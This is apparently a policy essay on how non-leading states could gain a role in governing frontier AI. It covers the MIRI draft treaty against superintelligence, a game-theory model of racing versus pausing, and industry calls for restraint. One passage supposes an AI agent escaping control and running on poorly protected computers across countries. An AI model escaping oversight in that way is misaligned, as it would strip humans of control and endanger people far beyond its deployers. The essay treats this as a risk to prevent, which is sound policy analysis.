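The seabed authority's voting chambers suit a body in which every interest has several representatives. An AI chamber for leading states would have two members, the United States and China. If blocking a decision required a majority of the chamber, neither could do it alone, so both would probably insist on individual vetoes. Chambers could still help chip suppliers, which would have far more influence as a group of four or five than in an assembly of 193.

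### Ownership, speed and military value

Because companies own AI models, other states cannot claim a share by right, as they did with the geostationary orbit and the seabed. Intelsat's members still obtained votes over American technology because its owners needed those states to take part. States with money could also buy shares in AI companies. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that these companies encourage wide international shareholding, with protection against expropriation. Shares would bring income, but they would not have stopped the June cutoff, and the poorest states could buy very few.

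Speed is a more serious problem. The talks on Intelsat's permanent terms took 27 months. At the recent rate, the largest AI training run would grow almost thirtyfold in that time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while many institutions keep to fixed schedules.

Treaties can deal with some of this by letting a technical body change the numerical limits. One draft agreement on superintelligence lets the head of such a body change computing limits immediately, for thirty days, if delay would be dangerous, so it is very important who appoints that person. Such powers don't speed up the first agreement, so a small group with a text already written has a better chance of reaching one quickly than a conference of 193 states.

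AI's military value makes leading states less willing to accept outside control. The UN's principles on remote sensing, for example, left out spy satellites. Rivals can still agree on rules for a military technology, as they did for nuclear weapons. Hatz cites a study that contrasts two attempts. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible later, when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The treaty depended on this shared interest, which a non-leading state could do little to create.

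Supporters of wider participation answer that AI's harms cross borders. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel found that a local failure of AI agents could spread to other organisations and countries, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. This gives every state a reason to want a say, but it gives a state leverage only if failures on its territory could also harm the leading states.

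An AI agent that escapes control could run on poorly protected computers in almost any country, and other governments would need prompt warning. States without frontier AI could therefore add to the danger or help to prevent it, just as a state without rockets can cause or help to prevent satellite interference. The panel said it was not predicting a severe loss of control. Non-leading states could still offer incident reports and better security now, and ask for access to developers' test results in return.

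### Who would run a ban on superintelligence

The draft with adjustable limits comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Their draft would work like this:

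1. States would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the Californian threshold for a frontier model.
2. A run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
3. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.
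4. States outside the agreement would not get AI chips or the equipment to make them.

An Executive Council would govern the system, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would act by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. The council could invite other states to its discussions. A French or Korean company would therefore need permission from both the United States and China for a fairly modest training run, and its own government would have no vote.

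Scher and colleagues say that states with "specific leverage over AI development" could also join the council. They don't name these states and expect negotiations to decide which ones qualify. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have a strong claim, because the plan depends on tracking new chips and denying equipment to outsiders. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspections in Taiwan take place under a separate arrangement, like the one for its nuclear facilities.

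Other states would also have some power to hold out. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pact between only the United States and China would fail when the next country caught up, probably within a couple of years. Under their plan, holdouts would face sanctions first and possibly stronger measures later, so a small state would be wise to bargain before the two powers settled their terms. It could do so during the plan's first stage of confidence-building and transparency. The researchers accept that there is no political will for the full agreement.

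### Whether a pause could serve the leading states

Roussel and colleagues use game theory to argue that rival states might stop for selfish reasons. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of losing control of superintelligence. *C* is the cost of losing control, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. *W* is the advantage of winning, from 0 to 1. If two evenly matched states face each other and one pauses, the other does best to pause too when:

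*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e<sup>−*B*</sup>) × 0.5 − 1

*B* measures how much racing improves a state's chance of winning. With *W* = 1 and *B* = 1.5, one of the cases in the paper, the threshold is about 1.6. A similar formula shows that a state should pause even against a rival that races if *C* is above about 8.9. If *C* is between those two values, each state will do what it expects the other to do.

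The model includes only two states, and the researchers expect that more players would leave less room for a pause. But other states could affect the model's terms in three ways. A respected scientific panel could persuade leaders that *C* is higher than they thought. A trusted verifier could help when each side would pause if it were sure the other would too. Other countries could reduce *W* by promising to keep trading with whichever side loses. If *W* fell from 1 to 0.7, the two thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

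Nobody can measure *C*, and the 15 per cent is a rough figure based on surveys of experts. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, expert statements and the new safety institutes as evidence that leaders increasingly fear losing control. Most of the polls are American, so they are weak evidence of how Chinese leaders see the risk.

### Whether calls for restraint open a role for other states

Prominent people in the industry have already called for restraint. Roussel and colleagues recount that in March 2023 Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Two months later the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

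That statement was one sentence long and set no limits. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published another that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

If American companies or lawmakers turned such calls into rules, they would probably keep control of the rules, but the rules could still create work for other states. Any limit would need a measure of how capable a model is, and a group of foreign safety institutes could develop one and publish its methods. If developers had to wait before using a new model, other governments could ask for their own evaluators to test it during the wait. In exchange, those governments could apply the same limits at home, so that developers could not avoid the American rules by moving their training there.

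Such rules might also create demand for a verifier. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. American companies would therefore have a commercial reason to want China to accept similar limits, and both governments would then need to verify compliance.

Other governments can ask for a role before a law passes, and it will be easier to add foreign evaluators while the text is still a proposal. If the first draft admits only American evaluators, or the companies agree on a measure among themselves, other governments' chance of getting a role will already be shrinking.
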